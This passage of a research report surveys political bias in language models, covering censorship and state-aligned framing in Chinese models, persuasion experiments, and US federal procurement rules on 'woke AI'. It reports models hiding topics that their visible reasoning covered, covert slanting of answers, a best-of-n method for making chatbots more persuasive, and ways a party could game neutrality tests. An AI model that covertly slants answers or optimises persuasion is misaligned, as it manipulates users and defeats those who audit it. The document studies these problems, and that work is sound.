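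Pan and Xu tested several reasons, other than regulation, why Chinese models could differ from American ones. One is training data, since a model that learned from the censored Chinese web might lack the facts. In that case, the same model should refuse much more often in Chinese than in English. The models did refuse more in Chinese, but the difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. Training data therefore probably doesn't explain the whole gap, although the test is imperfect because some of what a model learns in one language carries over to others.

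Other possible reasons are that Chinese companies build for different customers or have fewer resources, but either should also affect harmless questions. Pan and Xu therefore looked at 30 less sensitive subjects, such as Deng Xiaoping and the law on charities. They first checked that Baidu's censored search engine returned information about these subjects. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on these questions. BaiChuan refused most often on democratic movements, followed by ethnic issues and protests, and seldom refused on leaders and policies. Chinese social media censors had treated posts in much the same way in 2011 and 2013.

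The timing also fits, since the version of ChatGLM in the study came out before China's generative AI rules took effect in August 2023, and it refused least of the four Chinese models. But this is only one model, and its academic origins may also explain its openness.

Pan and Xu do not claim that regulation caused the refusals. They compared finished models at particular moments and did not observe any company changing a model because of a rule. The same rules applied to every Chinese company, so they had no unregulated one for comparison. Data, engineering and commercial choices could each explain part of the gap. The wording of the questions may also matter, since a model might answer differently about Ai Weiwei if the question calls him an artist instead of a "pro-democracy activist". Deliberate restriction is the most plausible main cause given these results, but they cannot show how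 much of the gap comes from the law.

### When the reasoning mentions what the answer leaves out

DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so a researcher can check whether the answer leaves out a subject that the reasoning covered. For *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara asked R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 topics from China Digital Times, an archive of censored articles. They sent the requests through DeepSeek's own service in February and March 2025, along with 20 harmless topics for comparison.

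Only 12 of the 646 topics produced an error message or an empty reply. For another 72, about 11%, the reasoning contained at least one keyword from the topic but the answer contained none. This never happened with the harmless topics. It was most common for topics about the legal system, politics and history, and did not occur for technology or the environment.

Counting only errors and empty replies as refusals would have found 12 cases and missed the other 72. However, the keyword test cannot tell an evasive answer from a polite refusal such as "let's talk about something else", because neither contains the keywords. Some of the 72 are probably polite refusals. The test also misses answers that repeat the keywords while defending the government.

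The three researchers also looked for slant by giving R1's reasoning to DeepSeek-V3, having it write an answer, and comparing that answer with R1's own. R1's answers often lacked words that V3 had used, such as "objective", "government" and "transparency". On general topics, as opposed to specific events, R1 used "innovation" and "enhance" more often than V3, and the researchers note that both words are common in People's Daily, the Communist Party newspaper. This is weak evidence of propaganda, since both words are also common in ordinary writing about business and technology. V3 is also a poor baseline because it gives stock political answers too.

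### Fewer refusals and more framing

Yang and colleagues had each answer judged separately for refusal and framing, so that a fall in one could not hide a rise in the other. In August 2026 they reported results for nine small open-weight vision-language models, which accept both images and text. Seven were Chinese, and the other two came from Meta and the French company Mistral. The main test used 200 photographs on subjects such as Xinjiang, Taiwan and the 1989 protests, including 45 less sensitive ones, such as the standard portrait of Mao. The researchers asked each model, in Chinese and in English, to describe each photograph. This test and some additional ones produced 21,708 answers.

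Across all the models, 16.0% of answers to Chinese prompts had state-aligned framing, compared with 5.9% for English prompts. After adjusting for the type of test and the model's country of origin, Yang and colleagues estimated that asking in Chinese multiplied the odds of such framing by 3.67. The rate of state-aligned framing was higher in Chinese for every model, including the two non-Chinese ones. Refusals were slightly less common in Chinese.

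Pan and Xu had found the opposite pattern for refusals, with a small increase when models were prompted in Chinese and a large gap between Chinese and American models. This may be because companies deliberately train models to refuse, and the refusals apply in any language, while framing depends more on the text a model learned from in each language. The increase in the non-Chinese models supports this explanation, since they never had to pass a Chinese test. But as Yang and colleagues point out, comparing languages within one model cannot separate the effects of pretraining and post-training.

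*Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) found a similar difference between languages. It classified 82 of R1's 1,200 answers in Simplified Chinese as propaganda, and 58 of 1,200 from OpenAI's o3-mini-high. In English, the counts were 1 for R1 and 2 for o3-mini-high. Some of the slanted answers praised Chinese policies or achievements in passing, on subjects that seemed unrelated to politics. But DeepSeek's chat model did worse in English on Ko's questions about Taiwan, and Reporters Without Borders got nearly identical answers in Chinese, English, French and Japanese. Reporters Without Borders tested hosted chatbots, whose filters and prompts may impose the same limits in every language.

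The Chinese models used state-aligned framing more often than the others, in 12.9% of answers compared with 4.0%. The gap was 12.5 percentage points for sensitive photographs and 3.2 points for less sensitive ones, so a general difference in ability or style is unlikely to explain it. When the researchers asked about 52 people and events by name, 36.5% of the answers had state-aligned framing and 25.0% were refusals, compared with 9.8% and 1.4% for photographs of the same subjects. The rates for photographs may be lower because the model often did not recognise the picture.

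The most striking result comes from four successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen models. The lengths in the table exclude refusals and formatting.

| Model | Released | Refusals | State-aligned framing | Median length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 7B | August 2024 | 9.0% | 4.8% | 203 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | January 2025 | 5.4% | 7.2% | 328 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | September 2025 | 2.0% | 21.4% | 893 |
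| Qwen3.5 9B | November 2025 | 4.6% | 33.0% | 806 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the newer models replace a visible form of censorship with a hidden one. Their data only partly support this. From the first generation (Qwen2-VL) to the last (Qwen3.5), framing rose by 28 percentage points, while refusals fell by only 4. Even if Qwen3.5 had slanted its answer to every question that Qwen2-VL refused, those answers would account for at most 9 of the 28 points. Most of the new framing must therefore be in answers to questions that Qwen2-VL had answered without it.

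Better recognition could produce much of that increase. A model that identifies only rows of seated men in a photograph of a Xinjiang camp cannot reframe the camp. A newer one that recognises the camp can call it a "vocational skills education and training centre", as Qwen3.5 did. Framing would therefore rise with ability even if Alibaba had not changed its policy. Longer answers also leave more room for slanted sentences. But length cannot be the whole explanation, because in a further test the question "What is happening in this image?" made answers shorter on average and framing more common.

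The four models also differ in size, and the last has a new architecture. With only four generations, even a perfectly steady trend would not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.083). China's limit on how often a model may refuse questions gives companies a reason to slant their answers instead of refusing, but the experiment provides no evidence that the rule influenced Alibaba's training.

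### Can a language model recognise a slant?

Two language models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, scored all 21,708 answers, most of which no person read. The models used lists of the facts that a faithful answer should contain, and they had to quote the words that justified each decision. A keyword search could not have replaced them, because it found 73% of refusals in the same data but fewer than 5% of the answers with state-aligned framing.

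To check the judges, three experts who are native Chinese speakers labelled 200 of the answers. One of their guidelines was to ask whether official state media would need to edit the response. The experts agreed with each other on refusals 97% of the time but on framing only 65%, so framing is hard even for specialists to judge. A majority of them found framing in 41 of the 200 answers. Claude flagged 21 answers, including 18 of those 41, and GPT-5.5 flagged 20, including 19 of the 41. Both judges missed more than half of the framing the experts found and rarely flagged other answers, so the reported rates are probably too low.

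Missing some slanted answers barely distorts a comparison if the judge misses the same share in both groups. Because framing is relatively rare, the missing share roughly cancels in the odds ratio. Yang and colleagues rely on this argument for the effect of language, but it does not work for the models' country of origin. Claude missed all six of the slanted answers that the experts found among the non-Chinese models, but only 17 of 35 among the Chinese ones, which exaggerates the gap. By Claude's labels, Chinese models used framing 3.2 times as often, but by GPT-5.5's labels and the experts' own, the ratio was about 1.6. Because the study included only two non-Chinese models, Yang and colleagues treat the direction of the gap as more reliable than its size.

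The rise across the Qwen generations appeared in both judges' ratings, so it does not depend on Claude's errors. Both judges could still detect the newer models' framing more easily, because it became blunter. The share of slanted answers that openly endorsed the official position rose from 47% to 75%.

### What slanted answers do to readers

A refusal withholds information but does not argue for anything, and the reader knows to look elsewhere. Many will not bother, but some may search further, as people did after seeing the block page in Roberts's experiment. A slanted answer gives the reader no such reason to keep looking. Pan and Xu expect the greatest harm among people who know little about a subject, since well-informed users often ask sensitive questions only to test the model. The experiments below tested slanted or persuasive answers but not refusals, so any comparison between the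 two is indirect.

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to the situation of someone who unknowingly uses a slanted chatbot. The researchers gave each of 299 American Democrats and Republicans a version of GPT-3.5 with hidden instructions to be liberal, conservative or neutral. The participants first used it to learn about obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage found in a few US states. About 81% began by asking what the topic was, as they might with a search engine.

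Participants' opinions moved towards the chatbot's slant even when it conflicted with their own politics. On topics that conservatives usually support, Democrats who talked to the conservative version had about 2.7 times the odds of a larger shift to the right as Democrats who talked to the neutral version. The liberal version moved members of both parties to the left, but on topics that liberals support it had no more effect than the neutral version, apparently because the neutral version had already moved people to the left.

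Participants then acted as a mayor dividing a city budget. After talking to the conservative chatbot, Democrats cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised spending on veterans by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal version raised education by 5.0 points and cut public safety by 6.6. The slanted chatbots emphasised different things from the neutral one, such as "the safety of our citizens" or a more equitable society, but their persuasion techniques were not noticeably different. State-aligned framing often relies on selective emphasis too, although it also misstates facts.

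The largest experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested open argument. In them, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with a model instructed to persuade them. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinions by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, or 15.2 points among people who had initially disagreed. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained.

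A user who asks one question and leaves more closely resembles participants in the experiment's other condition, who read a 200-word message written by a model. GPT-4o's conversations moved opinions 2.9 points, or 41%, more than its message did, which implies that the message alone moved them by about seven points. A single answer can therefore change opinions, at least when it is written to persuade.

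The most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence. It produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple request to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When a 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the false claims do not seem to have caused the increase in persuasiveness. Telling a large Llama model to make things up slightly increased its false claims and did not make it more convincing.

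These results make the longer answers of the newer Qwen models more worrying. In one example from Yang and colleagues, Qwen3.5 spent about 900 characters accurately describing a march in memory of Tibetans who had set themselves on fire. It then called the march separatist propaganda backed by "foreign anti-China forces". The accurate detail may make the conclusion more convincing, although Yang and colleagues did not measure how readers responded.

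It is also easy to make a chatbot more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a separate model to predict which replies would change people's minds, then had the chatbot write at least 12 candidate replies at each turn and send the one with the highest score. This raised the persuasive effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the level of a 2024 version of GPT-4o. A party or ministry that had already trained a stance into an open-weight model could use the same method to make the model argue for it more persuasively.

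Lin, Czarnek and colleagues found similar effects before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. For *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in Nature in December 2025, they randomly assigned people to talk to a model that supported one of the two leading candidates. The conversations changed candidate preferences by more than video advertisements typically do. Science News reported in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that people moved towards the candidate they had liked less. According to a summary of the paper, roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later, which is close to the British result.

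### Whether people notice, and whether it helps

In the experiment by Fisher and colleagues, 54% of those who used a slanted chatbot recognised the slant. Their opinions and budgets moved about as much as those of people who had not. This is only weak evidence that awareness offers no protection, because the groups were small and the researchers could not assign people at random to notice. Those who noticed may have had the most heavily slanted conversations, which would hide any benefit of noticing. People who reported knowing more about AI than most were somewhat less affected on a few of the measures.

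Later experiments did assign awareness at random, by warning some people before the conversation. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), 2,144 Americans each discussed with ChatGPT an economic policy on which they disagreed with most economists. On average, they moved 1.2 points towards the economists' view on a scale from 0 to 4. Some had first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed, and this warning made ChatGPT less persuasive. One version included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

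*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a general warning before the conversation, with no mention of a party, also gave some protection. These results fit with those of Fisher and colleagues if a warning makes people cautious from the start, whereas someone who notices a slant halfway through has already absorbed part of the argument.

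Warnings can also make a chatbot less persuasive when it is right. In the economics experiment, ChatGPT was defending the expert consensus, and telling people that it was partisan made them less willing to accept that consensus. Somebody also has to know about the slant before they can warn users. Users of an app built on a Chinese open-weight model may not know which model it runs on, so they have no particular reason to be wary when they ask it about Taiwan.

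### Why the effects may be smaller outside the laboratory

Participants in these studies had agreed to talk about politics, and in most of the studies they were paid to do so. Hackenburg and colleagues consider this the most important reason for doubt, because people may be least willing to spend their own time on the long, detailed conversations that change minds most. For example, someone who asks a chatbot about Xinjiang while planning a holiday may read only two sentences of the answer.

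People in the election experiments also knew that the model would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). This may have put them on their guard, in which case a hidden slant would work better. It may also have led some to report the change of mind they thought the researchers wanted. Fisher and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding the slant, but their topics were so obscure that many participants had little opinion to defend. They also measured the change in opinion only straight after the conversation, so it may have faded later.

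In most of these experiments, researchers instructed the models to argue for a position or follow an ideology. In the photograph study, the questions were neutral, and the judges detected no framing in most answers. An occasional slanted answer probably has less effect than a chatbot that argues throughout a conversation. Real users also hear from friends, newspapers and other chatbots, which may contradict the slant or repeat it.

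However, an experiment with one conversation cannot measure the effect of consulting the same chatbot every day for years. Small effects could accumulate, or people could learn to discount a source that always takes the same side. The effect may also depend on the country. The participants in these studies lived in democracies and could easily check what they had read. In mainland China, a slanted answer repeats what people already hear from state media, so it may change few minds, but those who doubt it have fewer places to check.

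## The US order on "woke AI" and federal purchasing

President Donald Trump's Executive Order 14319, signed on 23 July 2025, limits which language models federal agencies may buy. It does not restrict private sales, whereas China's rules apply to every chatbot that a company offers to the mainland public.

### What the order prohibits

In his order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump argues that Americans will rely on AI to learn and get information, and that ideology built into a model distorts its answers. He names one ideology, diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and calls it "an existential threat to reliable AI". In American workplaces and universities, DEI usually means programmes to recruit and support people from underrepresented groups. The order defines it much more broadly for AI, to include distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating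 how races and sexes appear in a model's output, and discrimination. The definition also includes the "incorporation" of concepts such as critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias and systemic racism.

Some items on this list are much easier to check than others. If a model gives a false figure about race, a tester can look up the correct one. But psychologists study and argue about unconscious bias, and a truthful answer to a question about hiring might have to mention it.

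Trump gives three examples of the problem. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in the images it made. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. A third told a user not to "misgender" anyone, even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The order names no companies, but the first example matches Google's Gemini, which caused a scandal in February 2024. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people that month, 17 months before the order. Two of the three examples concern images, although the order defines a large language model by its "natural-language responses".

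Agencies may buy only models built according to two Unbiased AI Principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires it to be a neutral, nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model's output unless the user prompts or can readily see them.

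Under the exception, a chatbot may write a one-sided speech in favour of a carbon tax if a federal employee asks for one. Suppose instead that the developer has written a system prompt that tells the model to favour the tax whenever the subject comes up. Keeping that prompt secret breaks the rule, but if the developer publishes it, users can arguably see the judgment, and the developer has a good case that it complied. The order supports this reading, because it directs officials to let vendors comply by disclosing system prompts, specifications or test results. But a model with a published slant is still not a "neutral" tool, and the order does not explain which requirement takes precedence.

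The ban on encoding judgments also applies only when the encoding is intentional. Results from Ceron and colleagues suggest that a model can pick up a left-wing lean from its training data. The developer of such a model has not deliberately encoded a judgment, but the model may still fail the neutrality requirement.

### What vendors must disclose

The order gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies spend money, 120 days to write guidance. OMB's director, Russell Vought, issued memorandum M-26-04 on 11 December 2025, three weeks late. The memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), repeats the two principles almost word for word but leaves out "such as DEI".

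M-26-04 sets two levels of disclosure. At the minimum level, an agency must request the developer's acceptable use policy, a summary of how the developer trained and tested the model (a "model card" or similar document), guides for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. Large developers already publish most of this. If an agency wants more assurance, for instance because the public will use the chatbot, it may request further information, including:

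- training steps that affect the accuracy of answers
- system prompts, especially instructions for questions on which the evidence is incomplete or open to interpretation
- the kinds of output that filters block
- the vendor's own tests for bias, such as pairs of prompts on political topics
- any training that took place outside the United States, and in which country
- changes made to comply with the rules of any government other than the US federal government
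- filters, prompts or fine-tuning that a reseller added

The item on other governments would reveal the kind of hidden inheritance that Ito and Takaguchi found in Japanese models built on Qwen, but it does not forbid agencies from buying such models. Its wording is broad enough to include changes made to comply with European law, or even the law of a US state.

Agencies should, "where practicable", avoid making vendors hand over sensitive technical data such as model weights. This protects trade secrets, but without access to a model's internals, officials can't look for political directions like those Kim and Tam found in open-weight models. They have to judge from documents and the model's answers. A reseller may not know much more than the agency does, and Vought acknowledges that the available information depends on how close the vendor is to the original developer.

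Agencies must write the disclosure requirements into contracts as conditions of eligibility and payment, so that they can terminate a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a breach. Under the order, the vendor then pays for removing the model from the agency's systems. A single slanted answer is not enough to end a contract, because the vendor first gets a chance to fix the problem.

The memo contains no test questions or pass mark, so each agency decides what neutral means. Vought suggests only that neutrality will matter less than truth-seeking for some tools, such as one that summarises cybersecurity incidents. The requirements don't apply to national security systems, although Vought encourages agencies to follow them there. Free open-source models are exempt too, but agencies should check them before use.

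Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. M-26-04 expires on 11 December 2027, two years after it was issued, unless OMB extends it. The order has no expiry date, so agencies would still have to follow its principles after the instructions for applying them expired.

### Three versions of a contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that many other agencies use, so its standard terms affect much of the government. In March 2026 it published a draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026). After objections from industry, it published a revised draft on 17 June in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (GSA, 2026), with comments due by 3 August. The final text followed at the end of September.

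| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's duty | Make "commercial efforts" to follow the Unbiased AI Principles | "Ensure" that the model follows them | Make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity |
| Ideology | Neutral tool, with DEI named as a dogma | Neutral tool, with no mention of DEI | No duty of neutrality |
| Government's assessment | Tests the model with its own benchmarks, which it may keep secret | Must explain the basis for finding a breach | May test for bias and "unsolicited ideological content" |
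| Liability for removal costs | No limit | A limit set in each contract, after written notice and a failure to correct | At most 25% of the affected order |

The March draft was stricter than the order. It left out the exception for judgments that users prompt or can readily see, so a contractor could no longer rely on publishing its system prompt. It required contractors to carry out, as far as possible, any OMB directive on AI that appeared during the contract, so the requirements could change after signing. Because the government could keep its benchmarks secret, a company might fail without learning why, like the Hangzhou company that had to ask its competitors what China's regulator wanted.

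In June, GSA dropped the reference to DEI and gave contractors more protection. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists the main changes, including written notice before termination, a limit on liability and an assurance that contractors need not disclose weights. But the duty became stricter, since contractors now had to "ensure" compliance. The draft also listed the methods contractors must not use to embed partisan judgments: the selection of training data, fine-tuning, the documents a model retrieves, system prompts and other configuration. These include most of the methods researchers have used to give a model a political stance.

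Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to the June draft, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). The most detailed criticism of the neutrality wording is in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) by the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of companies that sell to the government. The coalition called the terms "neutral, nonpartisan" and "ideological dogmas" subjective and untestable, and asked for objective criteria or an established test. It also pointed out that no current model can guarantee truthful answers.

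Its other objection was that the June draft could make a firm pay removal costs because of how another company trained its model. Suppose a small firm builds a chatbot for a benefits office on another company's model. The firm controls the system prompt and the documents the chatbot consults, but any political lean is probably in the weights, which it can't inspect or change. The firm could follow every instruction about configuration and still owe those costs.

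GSA removed most of the disputed wording from the final clause. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the term "unbiased AI principles" has mostly disappeared, along with the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments. Contractors must still notify the government within seven days of a change that materially increases bias. If asked, they must also describe how they test for compliance with the principles, although the clause no longer lists them.

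The contractor promises reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity, but the government may assess the model for "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses. It may also suspend the model's use at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor dealt with the problem. A contractor could therefore keep every promise in the clause and still lose the business because an official disliked the model's answers.

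The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, as Robles (2026) reported in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*. GSA planned to include it in its main group of government-wide contracts on 6 November, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation", a departure from its usual regulations that it can make without completing formal rulemaking. As of December 2026, the clause is in force as GSA policy, but formal rulemaking and another round of public comments are still to come. The executive order also remains in force, so an agency that wants a contractual promise of neutrality may have to add its own terms.

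The rules on foreign models also changed. The March draft banned any AI component that a non-US entity had made or controlled. In June, GSA instead asked contractors to use American-controlled models as much as possible. Under the final clause, contractors need not pass the rules on foreign control down to suppliers of fully open models, whose developers publish the code and training data along with the weights. Models that publish only their weights, such as DeepSeek-R1, are not exempt. The distinction makes sense for political bias, because outsiders who can read the training data are more likely to find the source of a slant.

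### The case for neutral tools and the case against an undefined standard

The administration argues that developers had already built a slant into their models, so the government is asking them to remove one rather than add one. It also argues that the government, as a customer, may decide what to buy. Trump's order includes a statement that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" AI models in the private market.

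The second part is stronger. An agency that answers citizens' questions through a chatbot has good reason to want answers that favour neither party. Federal law already restricts partisan political activity by civil servants, and the same concern should extend to software that does some of their work.

Researchers have measured a left-wing lean in AI models, but the evidence only partly supports the order's account of it. Much of the lean may come from training data or the format of the tests, not from a developer's decision. The order's examples suggest that at least one developer deliberately overcorrected for race and sex, but they do not show how often federal employees receive slanted answers or whether any agency's work has suffered.

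Critics object mainly to the undefined standard. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), Upturn and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) signed a joint letter to GSA that named the Unbiased AI Principles as a key concern. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) collects reactions to the final clause. Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, supports testing for bias but does not know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. She worries that officials could label some content ideological and refuse to work with the companies whose models produce it.

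A federal employee might ask a chatbot how a carbon tax would affect petrol prices and get an estimate followed by a sentence about the damage from climate change. One administration could call that sentence unsolicited ideology, while the next could cite the same clause to call its omission a failure of scientific accuracy. A company that sells to the government for ten years might have to satisfy both.

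Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT thinks the final wording still leaves "a little bit of room" for an official to coerce a vendor, but much less than the earlier drafts did. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, greeted the removal of the principles with "Hallelujah". She thinks the changes reflect how unworkable the requirement was, both technically and as a contract term. Civil liberties groups and government contractors made the same complaint about vagueness, despite having quite different interests.

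Defenders could reply that procurement contracts are full of terms such as "reasonable" and "satisfactory", and that nobody has to sell to the government. Those terms usually have an established meaning in an industry, though, whereas people disagree about what counts as ideology largely along party lines. Published test questions would help both sides, since companies would know what to aim for and the public could see whether the questions were fair. (How to measure neutrality is a difficult question in its own right.)

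### Buying a product and punishing speech

The First Amendment prevents the government from punishing people for their opinions, but gives it more freedom when it spends its own money. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court let the government fund family planning projects on condition that they did not counsel patients about abortion. By the same reasoning, an agency may choose to buy a chatbot that gives balanced answers, or reject one that doesn't.

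A vague standard is also easier to defend in spending decisions than in criminal law. In *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), the Supreme Court upheld a law requiring a federal agency to consider "general standards of decency" when awarding arts grants. The majority reasoned that imprecise criteria do less harm when the government acts as a patron, but warned that the government may not use subsidies to suppress ideas it considers dangerous. Because the executive order names DEI, it gives a challenger more evidence of such suppression than the final GSA clause does.

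The government has less freedom to impose conditions that reach beyond the work it pays for. In 2013, the Supreme Court struck down a rule that required groups to adopt a policy against prostitution to get federal money to fight AIDS, because the rule controlled what they said outside the funded programme. The Court also held, in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), that the First Amendment protects contractors from retaliation for criticising the government, although judges must also weigh the government's interests as a buyer. In that case, a rubbish haulier claimed that a Kansas county had ended his contract because he criticised its commissioners.

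These cases are fairly clear at the extremes. An agency can turn down a chatbot that adds campaign slogans to tax advice, but it can't cancel a contract because the developer's chief executive criticised the president.

The cases in between depend on how companies build models. A developer usually sells the same weights to agencies and to the public. If it can meet a requirement with a special system prompt for federal users, the requirement affects only the product the government buys. If it has to change the training data or fine-tuning, the public's answers change too, unless it pays to train and maintain a separate federal model. Such a requirement looks more like the condition the Court struck down in 2013. The June draft covered both training and prompts, and the final clause refers to how a contractor will "design, train, and configure" the model. The government could answer that it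 now requires only reasonable efforts towards accuracy, and that this hardly forces a company to adopt an opinion.

A company would also have to show that its model's answers count as the company's own speech, and courts have not settled whether they do. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social media platform's choices about which posts to show as a form of expression. But in 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a case against the chatbot company Character.AI, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. A developer that trains its model to follow a published set of values would probably have a better claim than one whose model's lean emerged by accident.

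The order states that it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. This wording is standard and doesn't prevent a company from suing under the Constitution.

### Purchasing power and its effect on models

There is little public evidence that developers changed their models because of the order. Several were already working on political bias. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, three months before the order, it said that leading models had historically leaned left and that it wanted to remove the bias. OpenAI and Anthropic each published tests of political bias in their own models in the autumn of 2025, after the order but before M-26-04. All these companies may have wanted to please the new administration, but they also had conservative customers to consider. As in Pan and Xu's study of Chinese models, there is no obvious comparison group, because the large American developers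 all faced the same order.

Companies had a more visible effect on the rules. GSA received over 75 comments in the summer of 2026 and then removed the wording many commenters disliked.

A separate dispute better shows the government's power as a customer. In early 2026, the Department of Defense reportedly gave Anthropic an ultimatum to allow the use of its model for "all lawful purposes". After the company and the department fell out, all federal agencies were ordered to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*. GSA's March draft would similarly have given the government a licence to use AI systems for "any lawful Government purpose", and would have barred a system from refusing requests because of the contractor's own discretionary policies. In June, GSA narrowed the licence to the work described in each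 contract.

The cut-off did not last across the government. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that on 27 October 2026 GSA expanded an existing agreement with Anthropic that gives agencies a 40% discount on usage of its Claude models. The dispute was about what the military could do with a model, not about the model's political answers. It matters for value installation because it shows that the government can threaten a developer's sales to every agency over a disagreement with one. A company that saw this might adjust its model's political answers before anyone complained, and outsiders would find the change very hard to detect.

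### How the US approach differs from China's

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Language models that federal agencies buy | Generative AI services offered to the mainland public |
| Sanction | Suspension or loss of a contract, and limited removal costs | Warnings, suspension of the service and penalties under other laws |
| Named doctrine | DEI, which models must not favour | Core socialist values, which services must uphold |
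| Courts | Companies can bring constitutional claims before independent judges | Courts answer to the Communist Party and cannot strike down rules as unconstitutional |
| Exit | Stop selling to federal agencies | Stop offering the service to the mainland public |

The most important difference is scope. An American company can legally sell the public a chatbot with any political outlook, even if the government wouldn't buy it. In China, a company can't offer the public a chatbot that openly criticises the Communist Party, even if users want one and the company publishes its system prompt.

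The sanctions differ to a similar degree. If an agency ends a $4 million order under the final GSA clause because of a breach, the contractor owes at most $1 million in removal costs and keeps its private customers. A Chinese company loses all its users in the mainland if the regulator suspends its service. American companies therefore have less reason to be overcautious, though a firm that depends on federal contracts might behave much like a Chinese one.

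China requires AI services to uphold an official ideology, whereas the US order does not. But the order is not neutral either, because DEI is the only dogma it bans by name. A developer who wanted to be safe would check more carefully for left-wing slant than for right-wing slant. GSA reduced this problem by leaving DEI out of its later texts, although it remains in the order.

Like China, the US uses broad terms and leaves companies to work out what they mean, and officials in both countries can test models with questions the companies haven't seen. American vendors lack the published pass marks that Chinese companies can aim for, but they can complain in public, as Palantir and Nvidia did, and sue the government.

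American policy is also easier to reverse. The next president could revoke the order on the first day in office, or keep it but change which dogma it names. A company could change a system prompt written for federal users in minutes, but if it had retrained its model to suit one administration, it would have to retrain it for the next.

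## Telling the correction of a bias from the installation of one

A developer that retrains its model for one US administration and again for the next could call both changes corrections. The training method doesn't show whether they are, because it can move a model towards any target. A test would have to examine the target or the retrained model's answers, passing edits that remove a slant and failing edits that install one. Researchers and companies have proposed several such tests. A hypothetical political party can illustrate what each would catch. The party opposes a carbon tax, controls the retraining of a popular chatbot, and wants the chatbot to pass the test while helping the party's cause.

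### Factual accuracy

Accuracy is the test that depends least on anyone's politics. If a chatbot gives the wrong figure for a country's emissions, anyone can look up the right one, and replacing the error is a correction whichever side it helps. The test also reveals a crudely installed bias, as when an answer calls the tanks near Tiananmen Square a parade.

A chatbot can pass a test of accuracy and still be biased. For example, a party that opposes a fuel tax could train its chatbot to explain accurately how much the tax adds to petrol prices, but to mention the damage the tax would prevent only when a user asks. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim et al., 2026) calls this kind of slant "covert political bias" and lists 38 techniques for it, including selective facts and missing context. Word order can also slant an answer. Saying that a speech was received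 well but included controversial claims leaves a different impression from saying that it included controversial claims but was received well. A stricter test could require complete answers, but no answer contains every relevant fact, and people disagree about which facts are relevant.

Accuracy also can't decide questions of value. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* that evidence can show whether the climate is changing, but not whether someone should favour a carbon tax.

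### The midpoint of opinion

A model that serves everyone should arguably be equally distant from both halves of the public, but it is hard to decide which two positions should define the middle. Phan and colleagues had a language model write a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer on each topic, then rewarded the model they were training for answers midway between the two. They acknowledge that if these reference answers are skewed, the trained model will learn to treat a skewed position as balanced.

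The party could do this deliberately. If the left-leaning answer proposes raising the tax by $40 a tonne and the right-leaning one proposes no change, the midpoint is a $20 rise. If the party rewrites the right-leaning answer to propose a $40 cut, the midpoint becomes no change, and the chatbot is still exactly halfway between the two answers.

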